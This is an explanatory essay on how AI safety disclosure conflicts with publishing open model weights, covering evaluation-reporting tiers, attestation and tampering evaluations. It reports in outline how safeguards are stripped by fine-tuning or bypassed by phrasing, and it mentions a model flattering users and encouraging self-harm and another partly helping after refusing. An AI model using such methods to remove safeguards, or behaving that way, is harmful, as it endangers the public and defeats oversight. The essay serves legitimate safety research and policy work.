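# Where safety disclosure and open weight release pull against each other

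## What do safety disclosure and open weight release each ask for?

Companies that build advanced AI models face two demands for transparency. The first is safety disclosure, which means telling the public, outside experts or a government what the company knows about a model's dangers, tests, safeguards and incidents. The second is open weight release, which means publishing the trained model itself so that anyone can download, run, study and change it. Advocates often press for both under the single word "openness". But a company can meet either demand without the other, and meeting one sometimes makes the other harder or more dangerous to meet.

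### Weights, data and code

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that applies them to input text. Training, which is expensive, adjusts the weights until the model's output is good. After training, the weights hold nearly everything the model has learned. gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has about 117 billion of them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

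Most people use a model without ever handling its weights. They send text to a hosted service, which runs the model on the developer's computers and returns an answer. The developer can filter what goes in and out, keep logs, close an account, or replace the model overnight. It can do none of this to someone running a downloaded copy on their own computer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, lists the attractions of open weights: private hosting with no data going back to the provider, adaptation to a particular task, no cost beyond the computing, and a base that no provider can change or discontinue.

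People with a copy on their own machine can also study the model's inner workings and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can improve a model's Welsh or its grasp of tax law, but it can also remove a safeguard, meaning any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. People also merge open-weight models or compress them to fit smaller machines, and every modified copy is called a derivative. Some hosted services sell fine-tuning, but the developer runs the training and can inspect the examples. Size sets a practical limit, because serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They wrote it for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes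 weights itself.

Companies and journalists often call open weight models "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that the phrase usually overstates what developers share, because the training data and much of the code stay private. Without those, nobody can rebuild the model from scratch or look up what it learned from. If a developer removes virology papers from the training data so that the model knows less about pathogens, people who download the model can test it for gaps in its knowledge but cannot inspect the filter. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, complain that developers' reports often leave out how much data they filtered, which makes it hard to compare one attempt with another. Publishing the weights does not reveal that amount.

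### Reports, frameworks and incidents

Developers disclose safety information mostly through documents. A model report, also called a model card or system card, accompanies a new model and describes what the developer tested, how, and what it found. The most important tests here are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

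A safety framework is a standing policy in which a company commits in advance to thresholds and to what it will do when a model crosses one. The framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab has "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, in areas such as cyber offence and biological threats. A company files an incident report after something has gone wrong. California's frontier AI law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

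Outside researchers and journalists read model reports to check a company's claims. Businesses that build on a model read them to decide what protection to add. Regulators and government testers want more detail than the public gets, and they sometimes get it privately before release. Attackers can read whatever is public. A developer can therefore give a government the full results and everyone else a summary. It might also provide an attestation, in which an independent party that has seen the withheld material vouches for the public version.

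Weights are harder to share selectively, because anyone with a full copy can soon make it available to everyone. The nearest equivalent is staged release, in which the developer widens access in steps, starting with vetted testers, before publishing the weights or instead of publishing them.

### Every combination exists

Developers have answered the two demands in all four possible ways.

| | With safety reporting | Without it |
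|---|---|---|
| **Weights published** | OpenAI's gpt-oss (2025): report includes tests on deliberately altered copies | Meta's Llama 4 (2025): no public assessment against Meta's own safety framework |
| **Weights kept private** | OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024): report includes dangerous-capability evaluations | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025): no model report at release |

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned copies of it for harmful purposes and published the results. This is a tampering evaluation, which tests what a model can do after someone has deliberately altered its weights. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such fine-tuning tests from before the release. Meta published documentation with Llama 4, but Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment of the model against the company's framework, which contains no commitment to public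 disclosure. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no separate report because it was not a frontier model.

OpenAI appears in three of the four cells, with reports and releases that all came out within about a year. So a company's general attitude to openness does not determine what it will do with a given model.

### Why the two are usually allies

The Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety produced one of the fullest cases for treating openness as a safety measure. Mozilla and Columbia University held it in San Francisco in November 2024 with more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. The resulting paper, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), concludes that openness can improve safety by allowing independent scrutiny, letting many parties fix the problems they encounter, and involving more than one culture in oversight.

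Advocates of open weight release argue that safety depends on the whole system at least as much as on the model inside it. The same model can be harmless in one product and harmful in another, so the people who build the product need to test it and add protections, which they can do better with access to the model's internals. For example, some standard accuracy measures require the probability the model assigns to each answer, so outsiders cannot compute them if a hosted service withholds those probabilities. Google DeepMind has also published Gemma Scope, a set of tools for finding recognisable features inside the open Gemma models. Safety researchers could not build such tools without access to the models' internals.

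François and colleagues also borrow from computer security. They quote the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which holds that open security tools have helped defenders more than they have helped attackers, many of whom would get the tools anyway. (That last point concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.)

The research argument for open weights is hard to dispute. Even Casper and colleagues, who worry a good deal about their risks, credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. The analogy to software security is weaker. A tool that finds a software flaw helps defenders because the vendor can fix the flaw, but there is no comparable fix for a pathogen.

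People disagree even within computer security. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. His company used an open-weight model to help defend itself during a breach. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware crew can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. The Convening's participants included staff of companies that publish weights. It also counted weights, shared tools and public governance together as "openness", so its conclusion does not show how much the weights contribute by themselves.

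A recent case shows how openness and disclosure can support each other. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. AISI then tested the model on three simulated computer networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that it did about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June, which no open-weight model had done before. Both accounts can be true, since Kimi might have been even better at hacking with the data left in. But anyone who had read only Moonshot's account could have badly underestimated the model's remaining hacking ability. Because the weights are public, other testers can also run their own checks.

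### Three properties of published weights

Nobody can recall published weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face when they wrote. OpenAI could publish a corrected gpt-oss, but the existing copies would still work. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release.

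Permanence also makes an open model a dependable base to build on, but it means that a flaw persists in every copy whose owner does not update, even after a report discloses it. In a hosted model, the developer can repair a disclosed flaw for every user at once.

Anyone can also alter the weights. Filters around a model are trivial to switch off, and safeguards trained into the weights last somewhat longer. Developers of tamper-resistant training methods often report that their safeguards survive thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues found that even the best held for only several hundred training steps when other teams attacked them. Running even thousands of steps might take an attacker minutes and cost tens of dollars. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data from the start has worked better in some biology experiments, though one attempt with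 gpt-oss was ineffective.

Fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used data can weaken a model's safeguards even when no one intends it. A model report on an open-weight model therefore describes the version the developer tested, and derivatives may behave quite differently. It is difficult to track which base model a derivative came from and how it was changed.

Finally, no one can observe the use of published weights from a central point. The operator of a hosted service can identify its customers, look for patterns of abuse and enforce its rules. The publisher of weights can rely only on a licence, which is a weak safeguard. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work that their terms forbade. The same lack of observation gives a hospital with patient records a reason to choose an open model. The contrast with hosted services is a matter of degree,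 however. Tse and colleagues concede that closed developers have only a narrow view of what their customers build, and researchers can sometimes work out from the weights alone which model descends from which.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How much this matters depends on what open-weight models can do, and the best are now months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a general index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows daily until a better open model appears. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models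 they kept private.

The research group Epoch AI gets similar figures from its own index. Its *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of around three months in an October 2025 analysis and four months in a May 2026 analysis. It compares the four-month lag to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in hacking ability are a little longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, finds that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 matches closed models released six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which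 would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers this second comparison weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. By December, AISI judged that the gap had broadly held while both open-weight and closed models had become more capable.

It is unsettled whether open models lag behind closed ones further on hacking than in general. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 lagged less on hacking. Its cyber skills were similar to those of a closed model from February 2026, while its overall ability was similar to that of one from December 2025.

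AISI treats the interval as time for defenders to prepare. The interval also makes closed developers' disclosures useful as forecasts of what open weight models will be able to do. An accurate account of what Claude Mythos 5 could do on a network in June 2026 was also a forecast of what a model anyone could download would be able to do in November.

The two demands conflict at three points. First, detailed results of dangerous-capability evaluations can be an information hazard, where true information helps someone cause harm, or an attention hazard, where publication points people to a harmful possibility they would have overlooked. The same results can also be a reason not to release the weights at all. Second, developers redact what they publish, citing trade secrets and security, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a redaction is justified. Third, incident reporting depends on the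 developer being able to see how people use the model, and a developer that publishes the weights cannot.

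## When is it hazardous to publish a dangerous-capability evaluation?

Testers have to explain how they reached a result so that outsiders can judge it, but some of that explanation can help an attacker. How much it helps depends on which part of the evaluation it comes from and whether anyone can still fix the model.

### What an evaluation contains

Testers start from a threat model, a description of who might attack, with what skills and money, and by what route. They then write test items, such as questions about laboratory work or a simulated network to break into. Next comes elicitation, in which they try to draw out the AI model's full ability with careful prompts, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning. They score the answers, usually against human experts, and note any way they found past the safeguards.

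A published score may help an attacker choose a model, but it does not show them how to use it. A full threat model can reveal which route specialists think is most feasible, and an attacker can copy a published elicitation method or a technique for bypassing safeguards. Publishing a question about enhancing a pathogen alongside a high-scoring answer gives readers instructions for doing it.

Evaluators can still publish a good deal. SecureBio (2026), an organisation that tests models for biological risks, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52% on 322 questions about practical virology, better than any human expert who took the test. Three of its biologists also spent about 22 hours talking with the model. SecureBio found that the model sometimes refused a request and then partly fulfilled it anyway. It quoted one such refusal but replaced the user's goal and the tools the model recommended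 with bracketed descriptions, so readers can see that the model gave some help without learning what that help was.

The hazard also limits which tests researchers run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who study AI help with weapons development, or who publish their results, risk breaking national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Instead, they often measure how much AI helps with a harmless substitute task, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Those results are safer to publish, but readers have to guess how well they apply to weapons development.

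A written method also becomes more hazardous as its readers, which now include AI agents, become more capable. One of SecureBio's tests asks an agent to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific paper about it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that a later OpenAI model, in a version without safeguards, reached between 78% and 107%, depending on the task. With an agent's help, a methods section that used to save a specialist some time may now be enough for someone who could not have followed it alone.

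### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a March 2025 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, sorts the contents of a biological evaluation by who should see them. The Forum is a nonprofit supported by AI companies. Its director, Meserole (2026), listed six member firms in testimony in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Publications* list shows no revised version of the brief up to July 2026.

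An asterisk marks the items whose tier may change with the result.

| Item | Who should see it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | Public | Without hazardous details of the threat model |
| Scientific domain | Public | The sub-field can stay private |
| Outline of methods | Public | With one sample question for a benchmark, redacted if necessary |
| Methods of public benchmarks | Public | In full |
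| Human participants | Public | Expertise, training and experience |
| Models tested* | Public | Without drawing attention to an especially vulnerable model |
| Sample tasks* | Public | Only harmless ones |
| Method of analysis* | Public | Details that specify abilities useful for misuse go to trusted networks |
| Main findings* | Public | In summary, with risk levels before and after safeguards |
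| Results on public benchmarks | Public | In full |
| Limitations | Public | None |
| Full threat models* | Trusted networks | Mostly private if the possible harm is very large |
| Detailed methods | Trusted networks | Those of human trials may stay private |
| Detailed interpretation* | Trusted networks | Some of it can go public in outline |
| Ways of enhancing the model* | Trusted networks | Hours of effort or general principles can be public |
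| Specific vulnerabilities* | Private | Wider sharing after a patch or a set time, for example 12 months |
| Training data | Private | Developers can say publicly what they excluded |
| Private test datasets | Private | Evaluators can sometimes share them with trusted networks |

"Trusted networks" means groups such as government agencies, vetted researchers, other developers and key vendors. "Private" means the people who need the information to act on it, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency. Meta roughly follows this division in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). It describes a category of tests on workflows that lead to harmful biological agents, or to deliberate stand-ins for them, but keeps the tests themselves private.

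For eight of the 18 items, the tier can depend on the result. If testers find an exploitable vulnerability, the Forum wants the findings kept from the public until someone has fixed it. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than an overall risk level. Some experts want more openness than usual when a developer claims a model lacks a dangerous ability. The testers have looked for the hazard and not found it, so the details are safer to publish, and outsiders need them to check the claim.

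The Forum's rules on naming models do not quite fit together. It says evaluators should name a model that is already publicly available, because outside security experts can then help with the problem. It also says they should not publish which model has a vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. An open-weight model with such a vulnerability falls under both rules. Journalists and governments have tended to leave names out. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) recounts that when testers at UK AISI got a model to give a recipe for a lethal mixture, the New York Times agreed to withhold the model's name for safety reasons. AISI's trends report compared two unnamed systems released six months apart and found that breaking the later one's safeguards against biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort.

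Trusted networks also have gaps. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, the member firms agreed in March 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek are not members, so the agreement does not cover several of the companies that release the strongest open-weight models.

### STREAM and attestation

The Forum mostly asks what to hold back. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, ask what an outsider needs in order to judge a test. STREAM is a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, and 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on the draft. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

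- Threat relevance: which threat the test bears on, which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and a sample question with its answer.
- Construction and grading: how many questions there were, who wrote the answer key, and how far the graders agreed.
- Elicitation: which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, and how they drew out its ability.
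- Performance: average or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- Baseline: how human experts did on the same test, or why a comparison with them would not work.
- Interpretation: the overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, forecasts, disagreements, and how long staff had to consider the results before deployment.

A developer can get a full point, half a point or no points on each criterion. The standard covers only the reporting, so a developer could score well by clearly describing a bad test or a dangerous model.

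One of the two ways McCaslin and colleagues deal with hazardous details is to redact them within an example. They remove the pathogen, the trait to enhance and the genes involved from their sample question, and about a thousand words of laboratory procedure from the sample answer. The remaining text shows that the test requires a detailed protocol rather than a fact, and that the question is moderately difficult.

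A developer can also use attestation, which means showing the sensitive details to an outsider, such as a government AI institute, and including the outsider's statement in the model report. The developer then loses no marks for leaving the details out. For example, it doesn't have to publish the methods its testers used to get past safeguards if an outsider who has seen them can confirm that the testers tried hard enough.

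An attestation is only as reliable as the attester's access allows. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out a scale for what companies tell outside evaluators about their internal tests. At the lowest level, the company answers yes-or-no questions. Further up, it describes its methods, and at the top it hands over full transcripts. Transcripts let an evaluator catch a wrong method or a misleading result, but they may contain hazardous information. A reader therefore needs to know what the attester received. SecureBio has a useful rule of stating, when it redacts something from its own reports, whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. It also does not let developers remove unfavourable findings.

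The two schemes disagree most about how much to publish on elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues want a detailed public account, because a low score means little if the testers barely tried. The Forum restricts the details to trusted networks, though it notes that many experts wanted them public. Attestation is a reasonable compromise, since most readers want to know whether the effort was adequate and don't plan to repeat it.

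### One finding, followed through the tiers twice

In a hypothetical case, a model normally refuses questions about dangerous pathogens, but a tester finds that it answers when the user phrases them in a particular way.

If the model is hosted, the tester tells the developer privately. Members of a trusted network can learn that some model has this kind of weakness, but not which model or what phrasing exposes it. The developer then retrains the model or adds a filter. Once the tester has tried again and failed, they can publish. Anyone who copies the phrasing from the paper will be using the repaired model, because the developer has withdrawn the old one. The phrasing may still work on a competitor's model, so the tester should warn competitors before publishing.

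SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and tested it on requests to evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's external filters off, the model refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this on 30 October. OpenAI supplied new versions on 6 November, and the updated model refused every request in the test. OpenAI released it on 17 November, and SecureBio published its account on 2 December. Customers were never exposed to this weakness, because the filters in the production version had blocked every request throughout.

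Now suppose the weights have been public for two months when the tester makes the same discovery. The developer trains and uploads a corrected version. Hosting services and careful users switch to it, but an attacker keeps the old file. The Forum allows wider sharing once a patch has mitigated the risk, and the corrected version does not mitigate the risk from old copies.

Delaying publication of an evaluation by a year does not change the released weights, so it helps only if something outside the model improves in the meantime, for instance if DNA suppliers tighten their screening. Newer models might also make the old one irrelevant, which would lower the marginal risk of publishing. That is little reassurance, because attackers could then get better help elsewhere.

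A tester who finds a phrasing that gets past an open-weight model's refusals has three bad options. Publishing the phrasing gives it to everyone who has a copy of the model. Publishing nothing leaves hospitals and companies that run the model unaware that they need their own filter. Naming the model and the weakness without the phrasing warns them, but it creates an attention hazard by prompting attackers to look for the phrasing. In most cases the warning is probably worth that risk, because a determined attacker can fine-tune the refusals away without knowing the phrasing.

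For an open-weight model, an attacker usually gains more from learning what the model can do without its safeguards than from learning a trick for getting past them. If a tester discovers a dangerous capability before the weights are released, the developer can still repair the model or offer it only as a hosted service. After release, no patch can remove the capability from copies people have already downloaded, so delaying publication until the model is patched works only if the weights are not yet out.

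Moonshot opened its hosted Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Four days before that deadline, UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. They included scores but no attack method. K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company, against 28.5 for the strongest US models. It never gained full control of the target in 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

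It is easier to publish a dangerous-capability evaluation when the model lags well behind the leaders, but AISI also published its results for the much stronger K3.1 Pro. Evaluators seem more willing to publish such results for hacking than for biology, probably because defenders who are warned can repair their own systems even if nobody can repair the model. AISI does not regard that as a full remedy, and in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models' growing cyber abilities.

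### Results without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should test two versions of each model. The "pre-mitigation" version has no safeguards and refuses nothing, so it shows what the model can do. The "post-mitigation" version has its safeguards on and shows how well they work. Their recommendations depend on both results:

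| | Refuses dangerous requests reliably | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Probably safe to host or to publish as weights | May be safe to deploy, but the developer needs better safeguards before the next model |
| **Dangerous ability found** | Host with restrictions, and guard the weights | Strengthen the safeguards before any deployment |

The decision to publish a model's weights depends almost entirely on whether the model has dangerous capabilities, because people who have the weights can remove its refusals. Good refusals can therefore justify hosting a dangerous model but not releasing its weights.

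Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with chemistry questions. OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10–15% of dangerous requests, and GPT-4o complied with half. Although o1 complied about as rarely as Sonnet and Gemini, it and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, compared with 55% for Sonnet and 45% for Gemini. If 60% is the highest acceptable score, Sonnet and Gemini might be safe even as open-weight models, while o1 should be available only as a hosted model. With a limit of 80%, all four would pass. These limits are only illustrations. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability from questions mild enough that the models rarely refused them.

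For a hosted model, a score without safeguards describes something outsiders cannot normally use. They would have to steal the weights or defeat the protections. SecureBio could therefore publish, at fairly low risk, that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on its screening-evasion test with all safeguards removed. For an open-weight model, the same number would describe what anyone with the file and some skill in fine-tuning could obtain. A government or a hosting service needs that number to decide what to do about the model, and an attacker can use it to choose between models. (Tampering evaluations produce this kind of result.)

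Bowen and colleagues suggest that developers say publicly whether a model has crossed a threshold, but leave out exact scores if those are too sensitive. Government institutes would receive the full methods and results and write a public summary. This works well before release. Bowen and colleagues consider it clearly unsafe to openly release a model that proves dangerous, so the developer should withhold the weights, and attackers who read the summary would have no public copy to download. It works less well when a developer releases the weights anyway or testers discover the danger afterwards, because attackers can then use the disclosure, even without scores, to identify a dangerous model they can download.

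### Does secrecy hide weak testing?

A developer with a poor test can use hazard as an excuse for withholding its details. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an Epoch AI analysis of eight companies, accept that some secrecy is justified but doubt that it explains most of the missing detail. In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set one danger threshold at five times the score people reached with only the internet. That score was 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. Anthropic did not state the range of possible scores. Readers need that range to interpret the threshold, and it is hard to see how an attacker could use it.

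Ho and Berg add that companies have a reason to test lightly or report little, since a worrying result brings extra safety work. They found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk. Meta had tested the open-weight Llama 3.1, but Bowen and colleagues found that it publicly reported the chemical, biological and nuclear results in a single sentence, which said the model gave attackers no meaningful help. Meta did not say whether the safeguards were on during the tests.

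*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three of the more detailed reports from spring 2025, those for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against STREAM. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each fully or partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, fully describing elicitation, and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

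If hazard were the main reason for the gaps, most of the missing details would be hazardous. Some are, since a full account of elicitation could help attackers, and a sample question might too. But developers could have redacted the question, as OpenAI had done in 2024, or shown the elicitation method to an attester. Hazard doesn't explain other gaps. Google DeepMind, for example, left out human experts' scores that anyone could find in published papers. Reed and colleagues added those scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and came close on the rest.

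In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test with one correct choice per question. SecureBio later ran its harder version, in which the model must find every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%, an improvement the easier format had hidden. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when OpenAI's report came out. These three reports from one season show that developers could have disclosed much more without helping anyone make a weapon, but they cannot represent the industry, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time.

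Governments also withhold results for reasons other than safety. Participants in a test organised around a framework from the US standards agency NIST found 139 new ways around AI safeguards, which could have justified redaction. But people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials shelved the whole report to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder. Outsiders can't tell whether a report was withheld for politics or for safety, and an attestation would help them do so.

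### Does silence give the result away?

When developers publish full reports on harmless models and only brief ones on dangerous models, readers can infer danger from a brief report. If two of ten models are dangerous and the eight harmless ones get full reports, anyone can pick out the dangerous two. If four of the harmless models also get brief reports, because their developers are careless or secretive, only two of the six models with brief reports are dangerous. Better reporting across the industry therefore makes a brief report stronger evidence of danger.

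This kind of leak may let a reader infer that a model has a dangerous ability, but it doesn't show them how to use it. Developers of hosted models sometimes disclose as much themselves. Anthropic, for example, said it had strengthened Claude Opus 4's protections because it could not rule out that the model could give serious help with weapons. The inference matters more for an open-weight model, because an attacker can download it.

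Developers could reduce the leak by deciding before the test which details to withhold, and withholding them whatever the result. The treatment of the Forum's starred items instead depends on what the testers find. But fixed redactions would hide harmless details about safe models, which makes weak testing harder to spot. An attestation helps with both problems if every report includes one, regardless of the result.

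Withholding an evaluation is a poor way to keep an open-weight model's abilities secret. Attackers with enough skill and computing power can test the model themselves, while a hospital or small DNA supplier probably will not. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI models could help people with little biology training perform at or above expert level. The paper acknowledged that publishing this was an attention hazard, but it reported the overall results and left out operational detail, arguing that concealment would hinder governance, training and access controls.

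## When do test results argue against releasing weights?

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals, and may also train it to be better at causing harm. So before a company publishes the weights, it needs to know how dangerous outsiders could realistically make the model.

### Who might alter the model

Tse and colleagues sort possible attackers by their resources. Ordinary users rely on bypass tools that others have published and don't change the weights. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine with public software. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software around it for long tasks. The best-resourced attackers have data, expertise and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

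A professional team can strip the safeguards from released weights and upload the result for anyone to download. A developer therefore can't dismiss a danger just because few people have the skill to bring it out, although the largest models still need expensive hardware to run.

In a tampering evaluation, the developer's own testers act as the attacker. They decide what skills and budget the attacker has, alter a copy of the model as that attacker might, and run dangerous-capability evaluations on the altered copy. Then they compare its scores with a danger threshold, other models, or both. Tests of the released version give only a lower bound on what an attacker could get out of it. A tampering evaluation gives a higher and more realistic estimate, but an attacker with better data or a cleverer method could still get more out of the model than the testers did.

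### What happens when the refusals go

The simplest kind of tampering only stops the model from refusing. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, measured the effect of this tampering on Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and on Alibaba's smaller Qwen 2.5 models.

Ideally they would have asked each model realistic questions about weapons and had experts grade the answers. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be hazardous. So they measured two things separately. Accuracy was the share of multiple-choice questions a model got right on biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Compliance was the share of openly dangerous requests that it answered. Multiplying them gives a rough measure of what an attacker could obtain:

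effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The "safety gap" is the difference between this number after tampering and before it. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, and the altered ones complied with up to 95%. Tampering hardly changed accuracy, so Meta's safety training had taught the models to refuse these requests without removing the underlying knowledge.

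| | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on biology questions | About 55% | About 85% |
| Accuracy after correcting for guesses among four answers | About 40% | About 80% |
| Safety gap if compliance rises from 5% to 95% | About 0.50 | About 0.77 |

Only the first row is a measurement. The second corrects for guessing, since a model with no knowledge would still get a quarter of the answers right, and the third assumes the same change in compliance at both sizes. Correcting for guessing raises the larger model's estimated knowledge from about one and a half times the smaller model's to about twice.

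With the safeguards in place, effective dangerous capability stayed below 0.05 at almost every size. Someone who tested only the released versions would have seen little difference between a model that runs on a phone and one that needs a rack of specialised chips. (The 70-billion-parameter model was an exception, because it often complied even before tampering.)

Tampering by fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of the models' answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. A second tampering method, which edits the weights without any training, caused almost no loss.

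These figures are better for comparing models than for judging how dangerous any one of them is. A model that does well on harmless multiple-choice questions may still give poor advice on a real weapon, so the figures may overstate the danger. They could also understate it, because Dombrowski and colleagues only removed refusals and did not try to teach the models anything new, as a determined attacker might.

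### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained copies of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Other developers had usually reported how often their released models refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence of what the models can do once someone has removed the refusals.

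OpenAI's researchers played the part of a skilled team of attackers that could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used the company's own best training methods. They first cut the model's refusals to nearly zero without lowering its score on a general science test. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it a mixture of public and internal data, including exercises in its weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition puzzles in which the player must break into a system to find hidden text.

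They compared the altered copies with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three strong open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches "High" when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the altered gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should fall below that level too. The comparison with the open-weight models showed how much gpt-oss would add to what anyone could already download.

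| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biological knowledge that is seldom written down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
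| Four SecureBio tests, on average | About equal | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

On the long-answer test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, while the altered copy beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. But even the altered copy did much worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols.

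The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. The model had never refused on those tests, so removing refusals didn't help, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker looking for flaws in a private copy of software might manage that many, but on somebody else's live network the attempts would probably attract attention.

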